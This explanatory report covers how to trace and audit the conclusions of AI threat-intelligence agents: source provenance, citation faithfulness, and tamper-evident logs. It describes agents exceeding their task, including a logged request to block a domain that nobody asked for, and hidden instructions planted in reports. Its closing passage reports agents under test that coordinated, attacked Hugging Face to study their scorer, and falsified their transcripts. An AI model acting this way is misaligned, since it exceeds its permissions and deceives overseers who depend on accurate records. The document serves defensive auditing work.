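In STIX, references belong to a whole object, which may contain many claims. Relationship objects come closest to tracing a single claim, because a claim such as "this domain indicates Group A" can be a separate object with its own creator, confidence and references. Objects can also have a `derived-from` relationship to the objects they build on, so STIX can represent a chain of copies if their creators record it. If they don't, the hospital might receive three objects from three creators, each with a confidence of 80 and a link to a different report. Software that counts creators would then count three sources for a claim that came from one.

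STIX was meant for exchanging findings, so none of this makes it a bad format, but someone still has to decide what must accompany a finding. OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, therefore presents its voluntary Open Source Intelligence Standard as a complement to both STIX and ICD 206.

### Tracing the hospital's conclusion

These rules and formats contain most of the parts a trace needs. The table shows what the hospital's agent could have recorded for one of its claims.

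| Part of the trace | What the record holds |
|---|---|
| Claim | Report 1 says that Group A controls the domain |
| Passage | The exact sentence, and its position in the section on infrastructure |
| Saved copy | The report as the agent received it on 4 May at 02:31, with its fingerprint |
| Original publisher | A security company, which published the report on 2 May after examining a customer's network |
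| Derived copies | Report 2, a news article of 2 May that links to report 1; report 3, a blog post of 3 May that has the same list of domains but no link |

The agent first has to divide its draft into claims. "Group A, which has attacked hospitals before, probably controls the domain" contains at least two claims, and a source for one may not support the other. A judgment such as "Group A is probably responsible" usually doesn't appear in any source passage. The agent infers it from other claims, in this case that the network contacted the domain, that someone registered the domain in April, and that report 1 links the domain to Group A. The trace for the judgment should point to these claims, each with its own trace, so that an analyst who doubts the judgment can find the part she doubts.

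Citing the exact passage is important because threat reports are long. FINOS, a foundation for open-source software in finance, publishes a control that requires an AI system to give a verifiable citation to the specific source when its answer contains retrieved information. A link to a 40-page report could meet that requirement, but few analysts would search the whole report for one sentence during an incident. An analyst who is given the exact passage can check in a minute whether it supports the claim.

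The agent should save a copy of each report when it reads it, along with the copy's fingerprint, a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file. Changing even one letter of the file produces a completely different string. An analyst can recalculate the fingerprint months later, and if it matches the stored one, the copy hasn't changed since the agent took the fingerprint, provided that nobody could replace the stored fingerprint as well. A match doesn't show whether the report was true. Advertisements and visitor counters on a web page change each time it loads, so two copies of the same report can have different fingerprints. It therefore helps to save the report's text separately, with its own fingerprint.

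Suppose that on 6 May the company corrects report 1 and names Group B instead. An analyst who follows the link on 7 May finds a report that contradicts the agent, and might conclude that the agent invented its claim. She needs the saved copy to see that the agent correctly reported what it read on 4 May, and the live page to see that the conclusion is now out of date.

To find the original publisher, the agent follows each report's references back until it reaches someone who observed something directly. *From Unreliable Sources* treats reliability as the share of information that survives each step, and multiplies the shares. If a source passes on 90% of information that was 50% reliable, the result is 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. The exact numbers are hard to determine, and multiplying them assumes that the losses at each step are unrelated. But the method shows why a respected news site can't make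 a weak report more reliable just by repeating it.

Report 3 is harder to trace because it doesn't link to anything. The agent can look for sentences that match report 1, the same domains in the same order, or the same typo in a domain. A shared typo is strong evidence of copying. A shared list is weaker evidence, because two companies that examine the same malware will find the same domains in it. The agent should record how it recognised a copy, so that an analyst can disagree.

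The agent should keep the copies in the record after identifying them, because report 2 may add something of its own, such as a comment from the police. The hospital also needs the copies when the company corrects report 1, so that it can find everything that depended on that report, including claims for which the agent cited only report 2 or 3. The trace therefore also has to run forwards, from a source to every conclusion that uses it. US agencies have a related tool in ODNI's *Source Citations*, a machine-readable format that lets the people who collect intelligence see how, and how often, analysts use the intelligence they collect. A hospital could use the same kind of record to withdraw conclusions when a source turns out to be wrong.

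### Three reports or one?

Identifying the copies can change the conclusion a great deal, as a calculation shows. Suppose that before reading any reports, an analyst gives Group A a 20% probability of being responsible, perhaps because it carries out about a fifth of such attacks on hospitals. This figure is the prior. It is easier to update in the form of odds, the probability that the claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

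0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

Each report's strength is its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable such a report is if Group A is responsible than if it isn't. If a company would name Group A in 60% of the cases where the group is responsible and 20% of the cases where it isn't, the ratio is 3. The analyst multiplies the odds by the ratio of each independent report, then divides the resulting odds by one plus those odds to get a probability. A pure copy of report 1 has a ratio of 1 because, once report 1 exists, the copy would appear whether or not Group A was responsible.

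| How the reports are related | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| All three are independent | 0.25 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 6.75 | 87% |
| Report 2 is independent, report 3 is a copy | 0.25 × 3 × 3 = 2.25 | 69% |
| Reports 2 and 3 repeat report 1 after some checking (ratio 1.5 each) | 0.25 × 3 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 1.69 | 63% |
| Reports 2 and 3 only repeat report 1 | 0.25 × 3 = 0.75 | 43% |

The agent's "probably" would be reasonable if the probability were 87%. At 43%, Group A may still be the leading suspect, but it is more likely than not that someone else is responsible. The error also grows as more sources repeat the story. If two more blogs repeated it and the agent counted them as well, its estimate would rise to 98%.

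The prior and the ratios are invented, and real analysts can seldom do much better than a rough guess. With a prior of 50%, three independent reports would give 96% and a single report 75%, so the gap would be smaller. The calculation also assumes that the reports are independent both when Group A is responsible and when it isn't. Two companies that never read each other's work could still make the same mistake if they used the same faulty tool to identify groups. The calculation assumes a fair search as well. If the agent searched for the domain together with the words "Group A", it was bound to find reports that mention Group A, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

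Weak sources can together provide strong evidence if they are independent. *From Unreliable Sources* gives the example of two people who each guess a seven-digit number that neither remembers. Neither guess is useful alone, but if both name the same number, the chance of a coincidence is about one in ten million. The analyst must first rule out a common origin, such as both people thinking of a well-known taxi company's phone number. An analyst with ten minutes to spare would usually do better to check where the reports came from than to decide whether to grade a publisher B or C.

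Sometimes she won't be able to find out whether the reports share an origin. The hospital's report could then give the probability as about 43% if they do and up to 87% if they don't, with low confidence because nobody knows which is true. This is less satisfying than a single number, but it shows the reader what further information would settle the question.

### Where the trace stops

Some sources ask to remain anonymous. Suppose an analyst at another hospital phones to say that Group A has attacked her team too, and asks not to be named. The agent's report can describe her as "an analyst at another hospital, speaking about her own network", while the agent's hospital keeps her name and a note of the call where only a few people can see them. ICD 206 similarly lets an agency leave out parts of an endnote that are too secret for the report, as long as an authorised person can still find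 the source. However, ordinary readers then can't check whether the caller is repeating another source. She may know that her hospital was attacked but have taken the name "Group A" from report 1. Somebody with access to the full record should ask her where she got the name before the report counts her as a separate source.

ICD 206 requires agencies to remove all sourcing from assessments they release to the public. An agent that finds such an assessment can't tell whether it confirms report 1 or merely relies on it.

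Sharing restrictions may prevent the hospital from telling readers where a claim came from, even when it knows the exact source. Many security teams label what they share under the Traffic Light Protocol, whose strictest label, TLP:RED, limits information to the individuals who receive it. Even the title of a restricted report can reveal that an investigation is under way. The hospital can keep the full trace internally and give outside readers an identifier that reveals nothing about the source but that staff can look up if a reader asks about the claim. It also has to control what the agent reads, because if the agent runs on another company's model, sending it a restricted passage may break the restriction before the agent writes anything.

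Even the hospital may not know where the entries in a paid feed come from. Pangea Research points out that a reader can look up a court filing herself but must pay to check a commercial database. Two vendors may also have bought the same list of domains from the same supplier, in which case a hospital that subscribes to both feeds pays twice for one source. A hospital has less influence over vendors than an intelligence agency does, but before signing a contract it can ask for a code that shows when two entries share an origin, even if the vendor won't reveal it. Without such a code, the agent should record the origin as unknown and not treat agreement between feeds as confirmation.

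The last gap is in the model itself. If the model learned during training that Group A often attacks hospitals, the agent may state this without having a document to cite. NISO (2026), a standards body for publishers and libraries, says that the first generation of AI tools supported provenance and links to sources poorly or not at all. It compares this to knowing that Einstein developed E = mc² but not where he published it, so nobody can verify that he was the first. Widely repeated attributions can also be misleading. The Scholarly Kitchen's *Attribution, Provenance, Reference, Citation, and AI for Research Applications* (2026) gives the example of a saying that many people credit to Isaac Newton, although versions of it date back to the 12th century.

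The FINOS control covers only information that a system has retrieved, not claims that a model makes from memory. A stricter rule would require a threat intelligence agent to label every claim from memory as unsourced, then either find a source for it or leave it out. Leaving it out will often be right, because the models that Mezzi and colleagues tested were bad at recalling which vulnerabilities groups had exploited. If the agent finds a report containing the same claim, the report becomes the source. The model's memory shouldn't count as a second source, because the model may have learned the claim from that report.

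## Do the cited sources support what the agent says?

A trace records where a claim supposedly came from, but a person or program has to open the source to check that the claim is there. Researchers have checked a large number of language models' citations this way, mostly outside security, and many of the cited sources didn't support the claims.

### Four ways a citation can fail

The source may not exist. The hospital's agent might cite a follow-up to report 1 that the security company never published, at a web address that looks like the company's real ones. Anyone who clicks the link will find that it's dead, but a link can also be dead because the company took down a real page, which is another reason to save copies.

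A cited source may exist but not support the claim. Suppose the draft cites report 1 for the statement that someone registered the domain in April. The statement is true, but the agent got the date from its domain lookup, and report 1 doesn't mention it. An analyst who checks the citation might delete a correct fact.

The source may support only a weaker claim than the one the agent makes. Report 1 describes an attack on one customer's network. If the agent cites it for "Group A is attacking hospitals across the country", the group and the kind of event both match, so a hurried reader will probably accept the citation. The executive who reads the agent's claim may pay for defences that a single attack wouldn't justify.

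A source may also support a claim without having influenced it. The model may have learned during training that Group A attacks hospitals, written the sentence from memory, and then cited report 2 because it agrees. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call this post-rationalisation in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. In their terms, a citation is correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also influenced it. The sentence about Group A and its citation would look the same if the model had used report 2.

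An analyst who only wants to know whether Group A has attacked hospitals can check report 2, whether or not the agent relied on it. Faithfulness matters when the evidence changes. If the publisher withdraws report 2, an agent that relied on it should drop the claim, but one that answered from memory may just cite another page for it.

### Coverage and precision

Two measures summarise how well a draft's citations support it. Coverage, which researchers usually call citation recall, is the share of claims that their citations fully support. It leaves out sentences that don't need a source, such as introductions. Precision is the share of citations that support the claim they are attached to.

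Suppose the hospital's draft has 10 claims and 12 citations. Seven claims have one good citation each, and an eighth has two. The ninth has two citations to pages that don't mention its subject, and the tenth has one citation that supports only a weaker claim.

Coverage = 8 / 10 = 80%

Precision = 9 / 12 = 75%

A team needs to measure both precision and coverage, because an agent can improve one without helping the reader. If it deletes the two useless citations, precision rises to 9/10, or 90%, but the ninth claim still has no support. Attaching every report to every claim may raise coverage, but the reader then has to search through more pages to find the relevant one.

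The numbers also depend on how strict the judge is. In *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, the judge accepts a citation if it supports "some key points" of the statement. Under that rule, the tenth claim's citation would probably pass, which would make precision 10/12, or 83%. Buyers should therefore ask vendors how they count partial support.

Coverage and precision don't measure whether the draft omits conflicting reports or whether its sources are independent. Suppose the hospital's search also returned a report 4, in which another company blames Group B, and the agent ignored it. The draft cites reports 1, 2 and 3 for the claim that Group A controls the domain. All three contain the claim, so coverage and precision can both be 100%, even though the three reports provide only one independent source and the draft omits the only report that disagrees.

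The omission can change the conclusion. In the earlier calculation, which uses invented figures, report 1 alone gave odds of 0.75, or a 43% probability that Group A was responsible. Suppose a report like report 4 is three times as likely to appear if Group A isn't responsible as if it is. Including it lowers the odds to 0.25 and the probability to 20%, the analyst's estimate before she read any reports. A reviewer can't detect this omission from a score based only on the draft's own citations. The reviewer has to start from the search results in the audit log, list the findings that contradict the conclusion, and count how many of them the draft mentions.

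### What audits of research agents found

*Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) traces the standard way of scoring citations to ALCE, a benchmark from 2023. It also cites a study from the same year, in which only about half of the sentences written by search engines built on language models were fully supported by their citations. Many newer systems are "deep research" agents, which run many searches and write long reports, so their work is closer to threat intelligence.

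*DeepResearch Bench* (2025) tested AI research agents on 100 difficult research tasks. Google's Gemini-2.5-Pro Deep Research produced an average of 111 supported citations per report, far more than any other system, but Perplexity's citations were accurate more often. According to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026), citation accuracy on this benchmark ranged from 78% for OpenAI's agent to 94% for Claude with web search. The same paper cites DRACO, a 2026 benchmark on which the best system scored only 65% for citation quality.

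*Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) audited 14 models on 130 research questions. A program extracted each citation and its sentence, then opened the linked page. A language model then judged whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the sentence. The table shows six of the models.

| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the facts |
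|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

An analyst who clicked a few links and skimmed the pages would find little wrong with any of these models.

Citations became less reliable when the models searched more. When Onweller and colleagues raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, the share of citations that supported the facts they were cited for fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. They suspect that models mix up facts from different pages as the material grows. The exact size of the drop is uncertain because the percentages at the 2-call limit could come from as few as 14 citations for one model and 5 for the other. Having a hospital's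 agent search less wouldn't solve the problem, because the agent would be more likely to miss report 4.

The scores are much lower than the 78% to 94% on *DeepResearch Bench*, although many of the newer audit's questions may come from that benchmark. The scoring method probably explains part of the gap. Onweller and colleagues count a citation as a failure if the judge is uncertain. Their program also applies a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a citation can fail because of a sentence it was never meant to support. This penalises models that cite once per paragraph. The audit is good evidence that a working link to a relevant page does little to show that the page supports the claim, but an analyst checking by hand might reject fewer citations than the table suggests.

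Such audits don't show where in an agent's work the errors begin. In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) examined three open-source systems in which some agents search and summarise, others write notes, and an orchestrator assembles the report. They compared sentences from each agent with the material it had received, to separate the agent's own errors from errors already in that material.

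Agents that condensed one document at a time made mistakes in 0.9% to 14.9% of the sampled sentences. In Nvidia's AI-Q system, the agent that summarised all the results of a search together made mistakes in 62% of its sampled sentences, and the agent that wrote notes from those summaries made mistakes in 71%. These mistakes included missing or incomplete citations and invented facts. The orchestrator introduced 84.7% of the errors in AI-Q's final reports, and about 31% of its own errors were statements that its input did not support.

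The hospital's agent made a similar mistake when it shortened its findings to "three reports name Group A". Hirsch and colleagues tried replacing such notes with the original passages and telling the orchestrator not to use information without a citation. These changes raised coverage by about 5 percentage points and precision by 3 to 7. The gains are small, but the changes are simple and a security team could make them too.

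### Did the source influence the claim?

It is hard to test whether a source influenced a claim, because the answer looks the same either way. Researchers therefore change the sources and check whether the answer or its citations change.

Wallat and colleagues reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) repeated the experiment on smaller models and added a control that they say the original lacked. In one case, a model correctly answered that Heath Ledger played the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited an article about him. Khan and Bhuyan then copied four words of this answer into another passage the model had received, the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, and asked again. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary instead.

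Across four sets of questions, the planted words moved the citation for 2.9% to 14.8% of claims. The counts total 170 of 1,987 claims, or 9%, although the paper gives a pooled figure of 10.7%. The control rate in this version of the test was zero because the model had not cited those passages for those claims before. In another version, the planted passage was one the model already cited elsewhere in its answer. The model cited it again in 79% to 90% of cases, but the planted words did not raise this rate, which was 100% without them.

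Khan and Bhuyan also tested three agents trained with rewards for correct answers. These agents cited no more faithfully than the model they started from, and the experiment was large enough to detect a change of about 7 percentage points. Correct answers and faithful citations therefore seem to need separate training and tests.

For the hospital, this means the agent could cite a blog post instead of report 1 if the post copies the report's wording. An attacker might also fill a web page with phrases that an agent is likely to write, so that the agent cites the page. Khan and Bhuyan didn't test deliberate attacks, but their method comes close to describing how to carry one out.

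Abbas and colleagues instead took a value, usually a date, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. A model that repeats the false value has used the passages, and one that gives the original value has answered from memory. If the model gives both values or neither, the test doesn't count.

The six models answered from memory in 1.2% to 15.7% of the cases that counted. The rate depended on how wrong the new date was. For one mid-sized model, it was 4.6% when the date moved by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when it moved by 120 to 200 years, perhaps because the larger change made the date implausible. The four larger models attached a citation to 89% to 100% of the claims they made from memory, about as often as they did for their other claims, so readers could not use the presence of a citation to tell where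 a claim came from.

Models relied on memory more often for claims they could have made without any passages. For the same mid-sized model, 13.2% of these claims came from memory, compared with 2.9% of other claims. If this holds for threat intelligence, unfaithful citations will be more common in assessments of well-known groups than of new ones.

A simpler test is to remove a source and ask again. *Did the Model Use That?* (2026) counts a source as influential if the answer changes without it. In the hospital's case, this test would wrongly find that no report influenced the conclusion, because whichever report the analyst removes, the other two still name Group A. She needs to remove all three together, which she can do only if the trace identifies the copies.

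In one example from *ProvenAI* (2026), a model correctly answered that two film directors, Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood, had the same nationality, and it cited exactly the right two of ten retrieved documents. The researchers then removed each document in turn. Removing one of the cited documents made little difference, while removing any of seven uncited ones changed the answer or its citations. This is only one example, and a change in the citations alone was enough to count, but it suggests that an analyst shouldn't treat the citations as a complete list of what shaped the answer.

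None of these experiments used threat reports. The faithfulness tests by Khan and Bhuyan and by Abbas and colleagues also used much smaller models than most commercial products do, and mostly asked questions that Wikipedia can answer. Copied phrases and remembered facts aren't specific to those questions, so the same failures probably occur in security, but the rates could be quite different. Threat reports are long and often mention several groups, which makes it easier to cite a passage about the wrong one. But many security claims contain an exact address or file fingerprint, which is easy to look up. The closest evidence from security is the benchmark by Chen and colleagues, which grades source attribution as one of six qualities of a description, but a grade for a whole text doesn't show how many of its citations support the claims they accompany.

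### Letting a program check the citations

Checking every citation by hand would use up much of the time the agent saves. A program can do part of this checking in five steps.

1. It splits the draft into claims. Many programs split only at the end of each sentence, so one verdict may cover several claims.
2. It decides which claims need a source. The instructions in *DEEPRUBRIC* exempt introductory phrases and summaries of claims that already have citations. "Group A is probably responsible" could pass for such a summary, in which case the checker would skip the most important sentence in the draft. A security team should require support for every judgment, as US intelligence agencies do.
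3. It retrieves the passage, preferably from the copy that the agent saved. It also has to read far enough. The relevance judge in the audit by Onweller and colleagues saw 5,000 characters of each page, which is only the opening of a full-length threat report.
4. It judges whether the passage supports the claim. *CITECHOICE* (2026), a study of how the presentation of a page affects whether agents cite it, uses five verdicts: supports, partial, does not support, contradicts and unclear. The "partial" verdict catches sources that back only a weaker claim. The judge has to copy out a short quotation as evidence, and it doesn't see the page's title or publisher, so a famous name can't sway it.
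5. It sends everything except clear support to a person.

The judging step is the least reliable. Hirsch and colleagues compared the labels from their checker, which runs on GPT-5 mini, with human labels for 50 sentences. The checker chose the same label, such as "hallucination" or "no issues", for 76% of them. With so few sentences, the true figure could be from about 63% to 86%. The human labellers didn't always agree with each other, so some of the disagreement reflects cases that are hard to decide. Onweller and colleagues cite an earlier test in which a version of GPT-3.5 with extra training reached an F1 score of 0.80, but that model is now very old.

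Suppose that a week's drafts contain 100 claims, 10 of them unsupported, and that the checker catches 80% of the unsupported claims but also flags 20% of the supported ones. It then flags 8 unsupported claims and 18 supported ones, and misses 2 unsupported ones. If the security team's analysts read only the flagged claims, they read 26 instead of 100, but more than two thirds of those are false alarms. They should also read any unflagged claim that could lead the hospital to cut off a system.

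Using one model to judge another introduces new errors. Onweller and colleagues list several known biases, including favouring long answers and the judge's own output. A judge may also approve the claim that Group A attacks hospitals because this was in its training data, even though the cited passage doesn't contain it. Telling the judge to ignore outside knowledge may help, but agents that write from memory are already failing to follow the same instruction. A judge from a different company is less likely to share the agent's mistakes, but it still may, because both models may have been trained on the same web pages. If an attacker has hidden instructions in a report, the judge will also receive them and may follow them.

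Smaller, cheaper judges can miss obvious contradictions. Abbas and colleagues replaced the true dates in the passages, then used a small model that decides whether one text implies another to separate claims from memory from claims based on the passages. It did no better than chance. For one model, none of the 35 claims from memory cited a passage that contained the claim's date, and the judge still missed the mismatch. A plain text search for the dates would have flagged all 35, along with only 3.5% of the cited claims that did come from the passages. Abbas and colleagues explain the judge's failure by saying that a model answering from memory picks a source that agrees with it, which is a good explanation for ordinary searches but doesn't fit an experiment with altered dates.

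Programs should therefore compare dates, internet addresses, file fingerprints and vulnerability numbers character by character, and use a language model only for the rest. Hirsch and colleagues similarly check that every passage their judge quotes appears word for word in the source. However, a match doesn't show that the agent interpreted the string correctly. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a model mistook a commit ID for a file fingerprint, and this error would pass the check because the ID was in the article.

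### CyberClear: repeating the attack

When an agent reconstructs an attack from a network's own logs, there may be no published passage to check its conclusions against. The hospital's agent might conclude that the attacker downloaded a program from the suspicious domain and used it to scan the network. Chen, Huo and colleagues (2026) check such conclusions in *CYBERCLEAR* by repeating the supposed steps.

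CyberClear is a benchmark of 450 cases built from public collections of attack logs. The agent receives only the logs and has to work out which account, program or file did what, and in which order. The same researchers built CyberProvenance, a system that divides this work among three agents. The first reads the logs in pieces, stores the evidence and proposes a sequence of steps. The second runs those steps on isolated virtual machines, using tools that imitate known attack techniques, and records the traces the steps leave. The third compares the results with the original evidence and sends doubtful steps back for revision.

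In one case, a competing system concluded that a Python program had started a tool for changing terminal settings. The log showed that Python had started a command shell, which then started the tool. CyberProvenance got the order right. Getting it wrong can mislead defenders about which program to block.

With GPT-5.6-Terra, CyberProvenance averaged 0.72 out of 1 on five measures of accuracy. Without the step that repeats the attack, the average fell to 0.65, below two competing systems using the same model (0.68 and 0.67). This was the largest drop from removing any one part. Removing the evidence store lowered the average almost as much, which suggests that keeping careful records matters about as much as repeating the attack. Even the full system scored only 0.63 on a strict measure of how much of an attack it reconstructs correctly before its first error.

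The results have some weaknesses. Only 132 of the 450 cases have more than one step, and only 10 count as hard. Claude Opus 4.8 drafted the reference answers, which security experts then reviewed. Another language model, GLM-5.2, did the scoring. Its scores had correlations of about 0.94 with those of two human experts, but correlations can be that high even if its scores are consistently too high.

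Repeating a step in a laboratory shows that the step is possible and what traces it leaves. If the traces match the hospital's logs, the agent's explanation becomes more plausible, but a different step might leave the same traces. Chen, Huo and colleagues acknowledge that one attack technique can take several forms, and they choose the form that best fits the logs. The method also needs an isolated laboratory, which many hospitals don't have. The method can't show who was responsible, because if Group A and Group B use the same tools, the laboratory will produce the same logs for both.

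## What must the audit log record, and when can it be trusted?

Just as the hospital's network logs let an agent reconstruct an attack, the agent's audit log has to let other people reconstruct the agent's work. They may need to do this months later, when the company whose server was blocked asks the hospital why. Asking the agent wouldn't settle the matter, because the model would write a new account that may not match what happened.

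### What the record has to contain

| Part of the record | What the hospital keeps | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent and owner | The agent's own account name, its software version, the run number and the person responsible for it | Nobody can tell the agent's changes from an analyst's |
| Task | The exact wording, and who or what sent it | A reviewer can't see that the question assumed a known group |
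| Model and prompt | The exact model version, its settings and the full instructions | Nobody can tell whether an update changed the answers |
| Documents as retrieved | Every search result, including unopened ones, and a saved copy of each document the agent read | An ignored report leaves no trace |
| Tool calls | The full request and the full response, including error messages | A failed search looks like a search that found nothing |
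| Permissions | What the agent could do at the time, and any requests the system refused | Nobody notices that the agent tried to exceed its task |
| Messages between agents | The text, sender, recipient and time | A reviewer can't find the agent that introduced a mistake |
| Drafts and approvals | Every version, and who approved which one | An approval may belong to a different draft |

If the model produces reasoning text, the hospital should keep that too, though it is uncertain evidence of the model's real reasons.

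Some proposals call for recording less than this. ASIS International's *How to Set-Up Your Reasoning Forensics Black Box*, by the security manager Steve Tidwell, proposes storing a fingerprint of every outside file that the agent took in during the ten minutes before a decision. The fingerprints are a good idea, but ten minutes is too short for an agent that may read for an hour before reaching a conclusion. A report also can't be reconstructed from its fingerprint, so the hospital still needs a copy of the report itself.

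### A short log for the hospital

In the log below, the gateway is a program that all of the agent's requests to the model and to its tools must pass through.

| No. | Time on 4 May | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 02:29 | Alert system | Starts run 118 of the threat agent, version 3.2. Owner: head of threat intelligence. Task: "Which group is behind this domain?" |
| 2 | 02:29 | Gateway | Model version and settings; instructions, version 14. Permissions: search reports, look up domains, search network logs, save drafts |
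| 3 | 02:30 | Gateway | Search for the domain name returns reports 1, 2, 3 and 4 |
| 4 | 02:31 | Gateway | Agent opens report 1; gateway saves a copy |
| 5 | 02:33 | Gateway | Domain lookup returns a registration date of 11 April |
| 6 | 02:34 | Gateway | Network log search finds two machines that contacted the domain |
| 7 | 02:35 | Gateway | Agent opens reports 2 and 3; gateway saves copies |
| 8 | 02:36 | Gateway | Agent's note: "Three reports name Group A" |
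| 9 | 02:36 | Gateway | Agent saves draft 1: "Group A is probably responsible" |
| 10 | 02:37 | Gateway | Gateway refuses the agent's request to block the domain |
| 11 | 07:52 | Review system | Analyst opens draft 1 |
| 12 | 07:53 | Review system | Analyst approves draft 1, fingerprint 47d0… |

A reviewer who compares entries 3, 4 and 7 can see that the search returned report 4 and that the agent never opened it. Entry 10 also needs an explanation, because nobody asked the agent to block anything. The saved copies would show whether one of the reports contained a hidden instruction to block something.

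The log doesn't show why the agent ignored report 4, or whether the analyst thought about the draft during the minute before she approved it.

### When an agent's changes look like an analyst's

GNAT is an open-source threat intelligence platform whose agents could fetch intelligence, add context to indicators, export STIX files and trigger automated responses. According to the project's design record, *Agent Governance Layer* (2026), the platform's log didn't distinguish the agents' actions from those of analysts. If an agent altered an indicator, nobody could find out which agent had done it, in what context, or whether a person had authorised it. An analyst might therefore leave a wrong indicator alone because she assumed that a colleague had checked it.

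The project solved this by sending every agent action through one component, which checks the agent's permissions and writes a record even when it refuses the action. The record holds the agent's identifier, the type of action, the object affected, the result, the approver if there was one, and the times of the request and the action. It could show, for example, that a research agent changed an indicator at 02:36. But it has no fields for the model version, the prompt version or the source documents, so it could not show which report led the agent to make the change.

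The permissions log has a smaller gap. GNAT stores any exceptions to an agent's normal permissions as they stood at the start of a session, so the log wouldn't include exceptions granted later in the session. The design record calls the audit trail "immutable", but doesn't describe any way to detect changes to stored entries.

### How a hash chain reveals changes

Suppose someone at the hospital wants to hide the fact that the search returned report 4. In an ordinary database, an administrator could delete it from entry 3 and leave no sign. A hash chain makes the deletion visible by including the previous entry's fingerprint in the calculation of each new one:

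h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the function that calculates a fingerprint, or hash, and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with entry i. The chain works like this:

1. The logging program starts from a fixed value, h(0).
2. It combines h(0) with entry 1, calculates h(1) and stores it beside the entry.
3. It combines h(1) with entry 2 to get h(2), and continues in the same way, so each fingerprint depends on every earlier entry.
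4. A reviewer later repeats the calculation from the start and compares the results with the stored fingerprints.

The table shows what the reviewer would find after the deletion. The fingerprints are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Stored fingerprint | Recalculated after the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 71be | 71be |
| 3 | e07c | 31b8 |
| 4 | 9f42 | c6d5 |
| 12 | 20aa | 8e19 |

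The administrator can get around this check by recalculating every fingerprint from entry 3 onwards and replacing the stored ones, which makes the altered chain consistent. *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes an authorisation system for agents, acknowledges that someone with enough access can rewrite the system's whole log table this way, and that only a fingerprint held elsewhere will reveal it. The system therefore lets operators copy the latest fingerprint to external storage where entries can be added but not changed. The copy also reveals when someone has deleted the last few entries, a simpler attack that leaves a shorter but still valid chain.

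The longer the hospital waits between sending out fingerprints, the more entries an intruder can rewrite undetected. If it sends one to its auditor every midnight, an intruder who gets in at 15:00 can rewrite fifteen hours of entries without contradicting anything the auditor holds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a system that publishes its fingerprints on a blockchain, a database that many organisations hold jointly. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) also uses a blockchain, but says that a timestamping service or another append-only log may offer similar protection. For a hospital, an hourly message to its auditor would probably be enough.

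### Proving one entry with a Merkle tree

A hash chain is inefficient when an outsider needs to check only one entry. Suppose the security company behind report 1 asks the hospital to prove that it read the report on 4 May. The company would have to follow the calculation from that entry to the latest fingerprint, which could require a very long list of later entries or their hashes.

A Merkle tree arranges the fingerprints in pairs instead. For a log of eight entries, the program calculates a fingerprint for each entry, combines them in pairs to get four new fingerprints, combines those to get two, and combines these to get a single one, called the root. To prove that entry 4 belongs to the log, the hospital provides the entry and three fingerprints:

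- the fingerprint of entry 3, which the company combines with that of entry 4
- the joint fingerprint of entries 1 and 2, which it combines with the result
- the joint fingerprint of entries 5 to 8, which it combines with that result to get the root

If the calculated root matches the one the hospital published earlier, entry 4 was in the log. The company can check this without seeing the contents of the other seven entries.

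Each doubling of the log adds one fingerprint to the proof, so about 20 are enough for a log of a million entries. *Right to History* (2026) cites earlier work in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. A similar proof shows that today's log still contains all of yesterday's entries, unchanged. Certificate Transparency, the public record of the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, has run on such trees for years, so the method works at a very large scale.

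A hospital that only wants to protect its own log can use a hash chain, which is simpler. A hash tree is useful when outsiders need to check individual entries without seeing the rest of the log, which is often secret in threat intelligence.

### Why the agent must not write its own log

Neither a chain nor a tree proves that an entry was true or that the log is complete. If the agent writes "opened report 4" without opening it, the chain will protect that false entry as well as it protects the true ones. Nor can the chain reveal an event that the agent never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* explicitly excludes completeness from its goals because its recorder can't guarantee that every event reaches it.

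*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) also distinguishes whether a log is complete from whether anyone has changed its entries. Signatures and hash chains protect only what is already in the log, because a program can calculate valid fingerprints for whatever entries it receives. To test completeness, an auditor needs a record that the agent doesn't write. Vendors offer signed logs as audit trails, and a buyer could easily take "tamper-evident" to mean "complete".

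An agent can write a false or incomplete log without intending to deceive. When the hospital's agent wrote its note, it no longer had the information that two reports were copies, and a log made of such notes would have the same gap. A report could also contain a hidden instruction to leave that report out of the log.

In July 2026, some agents deliberately falsified their records while OpenAI was testing them on hacking tasks, many of which turned out to be impossible. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the incident in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another found a way to exchange messages on a shared board. Around 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

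The agents wrongly believed that the scorer would read their transcripts to check for cheating, so they looked for ways to alter the transcripts. METR estimates that over 7% of the transcripts it examined contained falsified actions, where an agent appeared to run one command but ran another. All the examples METR found were small tests and easy to spot. It found no agent that had managed to change a transcript afterwards, but couldn't rule this out.

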